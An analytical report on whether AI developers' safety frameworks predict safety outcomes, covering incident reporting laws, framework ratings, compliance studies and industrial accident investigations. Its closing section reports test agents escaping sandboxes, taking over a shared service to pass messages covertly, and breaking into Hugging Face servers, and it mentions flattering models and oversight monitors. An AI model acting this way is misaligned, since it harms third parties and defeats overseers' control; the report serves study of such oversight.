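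These databases mostly contain what outsiders can see. When a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the event will reach a database only if the developer or an employee discloses it. Whether an event counts as an AI incident also depends on whose definition is used, and in July 2025 there was still no agreed definition. Wei and Heim use "incident" for events that caused harm or could have, and "issue" for the underlying flaw. Under this scheme, a coding agent with permission to delete files is an issue. If the agent starts to delete a company's code, the event is a near miss if someone stops it and a harm event if the agent succeeds.

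A raw count also gives the same weight to very different events. Wei and Heim's examples include a $25.6 million financial scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code, and each might count as one entry. To use either entry to judge a frontier safety framework, a reader would need the developer's name and the version and scope of its framework.

Older industries have dealt with some of these problems by setting up official systems alongside the independent databases. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim examined have done this. In aviation, the American regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity, so pilots have less reason to fear reporting their own mistakes. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The system is a good way to learn about hazards, but anonymity makes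 it harder to work out which airlines have more of them, so a system that attracts the most reports may be a poor one for comparing firms.

### Incidents that developers must report

In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that require reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. The rules cover quite different events. China's 2023 regulation is mainly about illegal content, so a developer's reports under it would contain little about cyberattacks, for example.

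California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is someone accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if this results in death or bodily injury. The National Law Review lists the other three as loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls.

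Most of this definition requires someone to have been hurt. If a thief secretly copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would fall outside the definition, although security staff at any developer would treat it as a disaster. Most faults in ordinary products would also fall outside it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that it flattered users too much. The fault affected everyone who received the update, but it would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

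Such a narrow definition will produce small counts, and a count of zero is weak evidence that incidents are rare. A developer that averages three incidents a year will still have none in about 5% of years (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so one year without incidents is consistent with an average of up to about three.

According to the text of the law published by the legal research service Counsel Stack, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the number of users or agent runs, so the state can't calculate an incident rate from the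 reports alone.

Researchers will not be able to compare developers from the published figures. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information. The report might show that there were six incidents in a year without showing whether one developer had all six. The state could pass the underlying reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, so some officials may be able to compare developers.

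Cal OES already accepts reports through a confidential portal for developers and the public, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but in May 2026 the page gave no count of the reports received. In *Trust but Verify*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment of how to implement the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the analysis now work for Cal OES, Anthropic or OpenAI.

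Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. This account follows a late-2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also grades developers on safety.

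A root-cause analysis could help show whether programmes work, because it could reveal that a safeguard failed or that nobody followed a procedure, which a date and a short description usually can't. But like California's duties, the EU duties that the Future of Life Institute lists do not include giving an exposure figure.

### When more incidents are a good sign

The formula for injuries also applies to AI, with agent runs or conversations in place of hours worked. Consider two imaginary developers:

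| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 1 million |
| True incidents per million runs | 5 | 20 |
| Share detected and disclosed | 80% | 25% |
| Incidents on record | 40 | 5 |
| Recorded incidents per million runs | 4 | 5 |

Suppose developer A has eight times as many recorded incidents as developer B, even though A's agents are four times safer. Dividing by exposure corrects for the greater use of A's agents, but the two developers then look about equally safe because A detects and discloses a much larger share of its incidents. To measure the real difference, a researcher would need to know the share each developer detects and discloses. A developer can't calculate that share from its own records because they don't include the incidents it missed.

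Counts of published misuse cases depend on how much each developer reports. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had been publishing reports on malicious use of its models since February 2024, including details such as how many accounts it had banned. Anthropic had published similar reports in March and August 2025, and Google had published one in January 2025. Meta reported on its social platforms but not on its frontier models, and the Institute listed no misuse reports from xAI. A count of published cases would therefore be low for xAI, more likely because it reported less than because criminals had little interest in its models.

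The bias matters especially here because a fuller programme usually includes more monitoring. A developer that starts examining its agents' logs will find incidents it would previously have missed, so a working programme can increase the recorded number. Fear of fines or bad publicity can lower it by discouraging developers from reporting. SB 53 tries to counter this by also penalising failure to report, but that penalty doesn't address incidents the developer never noticed.

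Incidents discovered by outsiders would help to separate the two effects. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may notice even if the agent's developer is not watching, as could have happened with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. If victims found fewer incidents after a developer adopted a programme while its own staff found more, better detection would be a good explanation for the rise. Researchers could also compare the incidents found by each group to estimate how many both had missed, as with injury logs and insurance claims, but they would need many more incidents than most developers have disclosed.

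### What tests of a model can show

Benchmarks avoid several of these difficulties. A tester gives every model the same prompts, for example a thousand requests for help with crimes, and calculates the share that get an unsafe answer. The number of prompts is known, the result does not depend on anyone admitting a failure, and a thousand answers give a fairly precise result.

But the result describes the model and not the harm that it does. The amount of harm from misuse depends on a chain of quantities:

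harmful events = attempts at misuse × share in which the model helps × share of those that lead to harm.

A benchmark estimates how often a model helps with harmful requests, and only for the tester's prompts. If one model helps with 1% of the 10 million harmful requests it receives, and another helps with 5% of 100,000, they help 100,000 and 5,000 times respectively. The first model has the better score but helps with twenty times as many harmful requests. The severity of the harm matters too, since help with a rude poem and help with a working cyberattack could each count as one unsafe answer.

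Testing a model alone can make the product look less safe than it is, because the developer may also use filters that block dangerous answers or close the accounts of people who keep asking for them. A developer that knows the test prompts can also train its model to refuse those in particular, which makes the product look safer than it is.

Tests of resistance to misuse are closer to real conditions because testers adapt their methods to get round the safeguards. Small samples are again a problem, because even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Attackers can also try repeatedly, so even a low success rate matters. If the rate is one in a thousand, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A real attacker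 might do better by learning from each failure, or worse if the developer notices and closes the account.

Using these tests to judge programmes can also be circular. Frontier safety frameworks often require a model to pass certain safeguard tests before release, so a developer that follows its framework will score well on them. Comparing frameworks with scores would therefore mostly show whether developers had complied with their frameworks, which is worth knowing but different from safety. To learn about safety, a researcher would have to show that better scores go with less harm later, as Bayona and colleagues tried to do when they compared safeguards on building sites with the serious injuries that followed. For AI, the researcher might compare scores on a misuse test with successful attacks per million requests over the following year.

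Tests of dangerous capability, such as how well a model can hack, measure the size of the hazard rather than a safety failure, much as the chemical study's score measured how much dangerous material a plant stored. A developer with a very capable model may have good reason to adopt a fuller programme, and may also have more users and more incidents. A comparison that ignored capability and use could therefore find that fuller programmes go with more incidents, just as chemical plants with fewer everyday injuries appeared to have more major accidents. Elliott and colleagues could correct for hazard because they had data on more than a thousand plants. Only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks, so adjusting for capability and use leaves very few comparable cases.

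## Ratings of AI developers' programmes, set against their outcomes

Comparing developers requires measures of both how complete their programmes are and how much harm occurs. Two non-profits rate the programmes. SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, scores the text of developers' frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute grades a wider range of safety practices. Both rely mainly on published documents and what companies choose to disclose, so a good score is decent evidence that a company has written a good document but weaker evidence that its staff follow it.

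### How SaferAI scores frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria based on the four-part scheme of Campos and colleagues. One criterion requires a framework to state the most risk the company will accept in each area, for example as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons.

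A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately but with important gaps, and 100% on one where it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers drafted the scores and two others checked them for consistency. The researchers weight the criteria by how important they think each one is, and each of the four parts counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic's total, for example, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or 34%.

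| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the twelve | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The last column describes a hypothetical developer that copied the best of the twelve developers' provisions for each criterion. It would score three times the median. The frameworks offer the most to copy on governance, perhaps because other industries have already worked out how to organise it. Only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit. No framework scores above 10% on finding new kinds of risk, so they offer almost nothing to copy there.

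The scores are low partly by design, because the researchers used a standard that they call aspirational, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's score of 34% shows how its programme compares with that standard. It doesn't measure the share of its risks that the company controls.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between 18% and 54% could make developers substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". That assumption needs evidence that the scores can't provide. The researchers explain why it might be wrong. A developer with good internal practices but a sparse document will score too low, and one that ignores its own detailed document will score too high. Developers also get credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so one could score points for a capability threshold that is set too high to catch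 a dangerous model.

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose this help and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can check whether G42 deserved its place. Even if it did, it would be unclear whether SaferAI's advice improved how G42 manages risk or only brought the document closer to SaferAI's criteria.

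The ranking of developers also depends on who rates them. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a separate project that looks at a broader range of practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, where Meta was more explicit and Google DeepMind more often used phrases such as "if deemed necessary". A study that used these ratings to measure how full a programme is could reach a different answer depending on which one it chose.

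SaferAI has changed both its scores and its method. Its 2024 edition covered everything a developer had published, including research papers, but later editions cover only the frameworks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), the July 2025 edition already used 65 criteria. SaferAI updated its ranking again in July 2026, so the scores above, which rate particular texts, may not match the current ranking.

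### How the Future of Life Institute grades developers

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. They could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and not every expert graded every domain. The Institute converted the grades to the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, averaged them for each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

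Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed.

The Institute graded the Safety Frameworks domain with its own panel, but used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Both ratings are therefore based on similar criteria for a good framework, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be. Only five of the nine companies had published a framework. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, could earn credit only for things like signing international commitments or having a safety team.

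The Current Harms domain comes closest to measuring safety outcomes in the index. It combines four sets of safety benchmarks with five other indicators: protection against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards, watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy, the company's record of safety incidents and its response to them, and military use. xAI failed this domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. Reviewers also considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides.

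The Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. For instance, it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights. Outsiders need more access to settle such questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as an outside assessment based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Neither rating is based on such access.

 

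METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to that. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which assessed the risk from AI agents they used internally. It covered one kind of risk over a single month. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. If they follow through, evaluators could check whether the companies with the best documents also follow them most closely.

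Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition before it and the 2026 edition. Because the ranking has been so stable, researchers have few changes in it to compare with changes in safety. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in 2026, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the Institute added the indicators on incidents and military use in the same edition, so a company's Current Harms grade could have changed even if its conduct had not.

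### Whether developers keep their commitments

A programme's procedures can make a developer safer only if people follow them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined commitments that sixteen companies made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders probe its models for dangers, and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

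The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, so the eleven companies with zeros may still have protected their models. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the eleven also do little model development, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't check the promises than that companies broke them. It also can't show what the promises changed, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, which would be a step towards measuring the effect of commitments.

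The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, has looked for breaches more directly. In a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it said that most of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments had not fulfilled every part of them by February 2025. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, later set out the group's case against three developers:

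- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI did not fully provide them. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.
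- **Google** updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 the same month, and its score on a reasoning test was 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that its existing evaluations applied, then that it had done additional ones.
- **xAI** published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

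Gallagher chose these cases to support an argument for stronger regulation, and no independent body has ruled on them. She does not connect any of the three releases to a specific harm, so they are evidence about compliance rather than safety outcomes. Still, two of the three developers are among the index's top three, which suggests that a good grade does not guarantee compliance.

Counting breaches would rank developers unfairly, though. Outsiders could easily spot xAI's apparent breach because its rule contained a number, but they could hardly show that a developer had broken a promise only to take "appropriate" measures. SaferAI gives more precise frameworks better scores, but precision also makes breaches easier to spot, so a developer could improve its programme and then appear to breach it more often.

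### What a score refers to after the pause pledges

Raters also have to keep up with changes to the frameworks. Many early frameworks included a promise to halt development if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause in version 3.0 of its policy. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges, in some cases by making action depend on what competitors do.

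The change may not have been entirely bad for safety. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said in an account quoted by Gallagher that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding one could force a costly slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. If he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it, and a weaker pledge may lead to more honest testing. But a weaker pledge also leaves a developer freer to carry on after finding a danger, and Gallagher argues that competition gives it a strong reason to do so.

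Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 existing commitments that had changed in substance. Developers had weakened, removed or moved to another document 230 of these (75%). By a strict standard, developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of all substantive changes, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

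The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If all of those count as improvements, weakenings make up slightly under half of the changes. That is probably too generous, because a new commitment can be as loose as "we may consider", but the frameworks did grow while many of their older commitments weakened. Zhu also relied on language models for much of the coding, and nobody else independently coded the texts by hand. When he had other models recode a sample, the effects changed in size by a few points but kept the same direction.

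Zhu counted 56 commitments that Anthropic had weakened, removed or moved between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its framework, along with 4 that it had strengthened and 26 that it had added. Anthropic's leading score of 34% from SaferAI is for version 2.2, so comparing that score with incidents in the summer of 2026 would test commitments that Anthropic no longer made. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded Anthropic after the change and still gave it the best mark for its framework, a B−, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

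It is also unclear which document to score. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law, which Gallagher calls significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. That is reasonable for judging a company's ambitions, but a legislator would learn more from a score for the document the company is legally bound to follow.

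### Studies that come close to linking programmes with outcomes

No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers with better programmes later have fewer or less serious incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, found that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance are still limited, as Gallagher notes.

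Developers may not know whether their programmes work either. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of twenty organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. It also cites research finding that even leading firms often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without one, a developer can't easily tell after an incident whether its framework failed, staff ignored it or it never covered the problem.

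The closest thing to a study of programmes and outcomes is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, by Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026). They searched reports of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database for signs that the organisation involved had followed rules from the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary American risk-management framework. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

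Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders discovered. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may directly improve compliance, but warn that well-run organisations may simply be more likely to have such monitoring.

A more basic problem is that they used the method of detection as part of their test for compliance with the monitoring rule. Finding an incident through its own monitoring counted as some evidence that an organisation monitored, so much of the gap follows from the definitions. The gap was far smaller under the American framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

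The study also includes only cases where something went wrong. Testing whether compliance prevents incidents would also require knowing how many organisations followed the rules and had no incidents. The sample also leaves out malicious misuse, which is a large part of what frontier safety frameworks are meant to address.

### Framework grades compared with harm grades

The index allows one rough comparison, between each company's grade for its framework and its grade for current harms. The Institute has not published this comparison, and the correlation below is this report's own calculation from the Institute's grades. The table ranks the companies in each domain, with tied companies given the average of their ranks.

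| Developer | Safety Frameworks (rank) | Current Harms (rank) | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− (1) | B− (1) | 0 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2) | C (2.5) | 0.25 |
| Google DeepMind | C (3) | C (2.5) | 0.25 |
| Meta | C− (4) | D− (6.5) | 6.25 |
| xAI | D (5) | F (8.5) | 12.25 |
| Z.ai | D− (6.5) | C− (4.5) | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (6.5) | C− (4.5) | 4 |
| DeepSeek | F (8.5) | D− (6.5) | 4 |
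| Mistral | F (8.5) | F (8.5) | 0 |

A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The squared differences add up to 31, so for nine companies it is:

1 − (6 × 31) / (9 × (9² − 1)) ≈ 0.74.

Companies with better framework grades therefore also tended to have better harm grades. If there were no real link, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 3% of the time in a sample of nine companies. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.94.

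Almost all of the correlation comes from the top three companies scoring well on both measures. Among the other six it is about 0.06, which is close to zero. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework but got better harm grades than Meta and xAI, which each had one. Six companies are too few to rule out a link, but there is no sign among them that a middling framework is better than none.

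Of the four companies without a framework, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than DeepSeek and Mistral in both domains. Frameworks can't explain this difference, so something else must, such as having a dedicated safety team. Something other than frameworks could also explain the results of the top three. They have the money to employ both people who write good frameworks and engineers who build good safeguards, which would be a selection effect.

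The graders might also have created some of the correlation, since an expert who thinks well of Anthropic may mark it generously in both domains. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many experts graded both. Using SaferAI's scores in place of the panel's framework grades avoids this problem, but they exist for only five of the nine companies: Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (16%). Their rank correlation with the harm grades is 0.82. With five companies, a match at least that good would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

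Test results can also replace the harm grades. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, ranked one model from each of four developers by how well its safeguards resisted misuse. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI held up best, followed by Google's and then xAI's. This ranking agrees with the order of the developers' framework grades, which would happen by chance one time in twelve. The comparison doesn't rely on the panel to measure outcomes, but it measures how safeguards perform in tests, not harm.

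The harm grades only partly measure harm. A company can improve its grade by watermarking its output or adopting a stricter privacy policy, and reviewers marked Anthropic down for military work. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) points out that the panel's concern about military contracts is not evidence that military use by itself makes a model unsafe. Some of the indicators are parts of a company's safety programme, so the comparison is partly between one part of a programme and another.

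Timing may matter most, because the evidence closed on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades, disclosed serious incidents involving their AI agents. If the panel had known about these incidents and lowered both companies' harm grades to a D−, the same as Meta's, the correlation would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.19. Grades that low might be too harsh, since they would partly penalise the two companies for disclosing incidents. But because changing two grades could weaken the correlation this much, it is a poor basis for predicting which developer will have the next accident.

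### How many incidents a proper test would need

A better study would count incidents at developers with fuller programmes and at those with thinner ones. How long it would take depends on how often incidents happen. Suppose developers with thinner programmes average λ₁ serious incidents a year and those with fuller programmes average λ₂. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the number of developer-years needed in each group is approximately:

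n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)².

A developer-year is one developer observed for one year. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

If fuller programmes halve the rate from 1 incident per developer a year to 0.5, the study needs 7.84 × 1.5 / 0.25, or about 47 developer-years in each group. With five developers per group, that would take more than nine years. If the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 instead, the study needs about 470 developer-years per group, or 94 years. In both cases, about 70 incidents would have to occur across the two groups.

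Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that incidents are independent and that researchers learn about every one. One flaw in a model can cause several incidents at once. The figures also assume that programmes stay the same throughout the study, which is unlikely because developers revise them so often. A smaller benefit would require a larger study to detect, with about 220 developer-years per group if fuller programmes cut the rate by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75.

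A study would need far less data if it counted more frequent events, such as near misses in which an agent gets past one layer of containment before another stops it. If developers with thinner programmes average 12 near misses a year, about 4 developer-years per group would be enough to detect a rate half as high among developers with fuller programmes. Five developers in each group could supply that within a year. Researchers would then need to show that near misses predict serious accidents, since everyday injuries at the chemical plants did not.

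## What accident investigations show about programmes in operation

It could take decades to record enough serious incidents to show a clear difference between AI developers. An investigator can learn from a single accident within months by comparing what the firm's programme required with what people did. Two industrial accidents are useful examples because both firms had put real effort into safety programmes beforehand.

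### Texas City and Longford

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, blamed safety and organisational failings at every level of BP. At the Board's urging, BP set up an eleven-member panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five American refineries. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called the panel's work independent and credible even though BP paid for it.

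The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had emphasised personal safety, which means preventing injuries such as falls, more than process safety, which means preventing explosions, fires and toxic releases. BP's injury rates had improved significantly, but according to findings quoted in Izundu's news coverage of the report, BP wrongly took this as a sign that its refinery processes were acceptably safe too.

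BP's work on injuries seems to have produced results, so this isn't symbolic adoption. The mistake was to use those results to judge a different danger. At the chemical plants that Elliott and colleagues studied, everyday injuries did not reliably predict that danger.

BP accepted all of the panel's recommendations, including an independent monitor for five years, according to The Independent. The Chemical Safety Board also wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to adopt new measures of safety performance. Rodriguez et al. (2011), in *Impact of BP Baker Report*, surveyed safety staff and decision-makers in the chemical-processing industry about how the report had affected their organisations. Such a survey can show whether people think their firms have changed, but not whether the firms had fewer explosions.

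The accident at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, happened differently. Esso Australia, an Exxon company, ran its gas plants there under a programme called the Operations Integrity Management System. Many people in the industry considered it world class, according to the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers. *Esso Australia Ltd's Approach to Risk Assessment and Management* (Gibbeson and Shinners, 1998), from the year of the accident, described three levels of risk control, from everyday checks in the field to formal risk assessments, each with steps for finding, reporting and following up hazards.

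On September 25, 1998, workers at one of the three plants could not restart some pumps. Very cold liquid kept flowing, and a heat exchanger iced over and ruptured. The escaping gas exploded, killing two employees and injuring eight. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, some of which had no gas for 19 days.

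According to Clarke (2000), a paper for a mining-safety conference, workers did not shut off the cold flow because they did not recognise the danger, and they did not recognise it because nobody had trained them about it or given them up-to-date procedures.

The Victorian government appointed a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that heard 53 days of testimony. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* reports that the commissioners called the management system "repetitive, circular, and impenetrable" and found important parts of it defective or never put into practice. They also asked why Esso had never done a hazard and operability study of the plant that exploded. Engineers doing such a study work through a plant's design, asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell. Exxon's investigators concluded that a detailed study might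 have identified the hazard, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999).

Exxon's conclusion is some evidence that following a programme can prevent accidents, although the study would have helped only if its findings had reached the people working at the plant. No one could have seen the problem by reading Esso's documents. Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*, put incomplete implementation first in their list of lessons. Their firm, DNV, was the inquiry's technical adviser.

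Audits and earlier incidents should have revealed that the programme wasn't working. Esso carried out many audits, but the Royal Commission and a later review criticised their quality. The plant also had warning incidents in June and August 1998, one involving abnormally low temperatures. Clarke writes that Esso either ignored these incidents or analysed them only as threats to production. He adds that the management system had become an end in itself, which fits Rae and Provan's concern about safety activities that do little to make work safer.

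In 2000 Victoria began requiring operators of major hazard facilities to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a facility is acceptably safe. OpenAI started to move towards safety cases in September 2026, after its own accidents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability by giving them tasks in sandboxes, with some safeguards switched off so that the results reflect what the models can do. In July 2026, agents taking one of these tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them complete their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two models were involved, but most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

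The agents also used a shared software service to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links this behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

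OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- **Late May:** an internal team noticed an agent using the message system and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5:** after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and tightened its settings, but the leaders of the response did not realise what the messages meant.
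- **July 7:** OpenAI restarted the tests. By the next day, agents were back on the internet.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened between July 11 and 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained it, then disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 it found evidence connecting its agents to the attack, more than seven weeks after its staff first saw signs of the behaviour.

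Both Esso and OpenAI treated warnings as less serious than they were. Esso saw the earlier incidents as interruptions to production, and OpenAI saw a damaged software service. Each firm had a way to report trouble, but the report did not reach anyone who both understood it and would stop the work.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that could have helped. They read a model's written reasoning and check its actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

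That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and a system will usually do well on the case used to improve it. An alert also has to prompt someone to act, which the alert on June 27 did not do. OpenAI has since tried to fix this by reversing the default response to the most serious alerts. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

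### Whether OpenAI's framework covered the tests

It's debatable whether OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applied to the prototype. The framework mainly covers new deployments, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI can also apply it to a model during development if it expects the model to pose a severe risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. The attack fell far short of the severe harm the framework is meant to prevent, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

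OpenAI had nevertheless described a similar danger in the document 15 months earlier, writing that models able to get past sandboxes or monitors could compromise its ability to control every other risk. It had identified the hazard in general terms, but its treatment of the hazard did not cover these tests.

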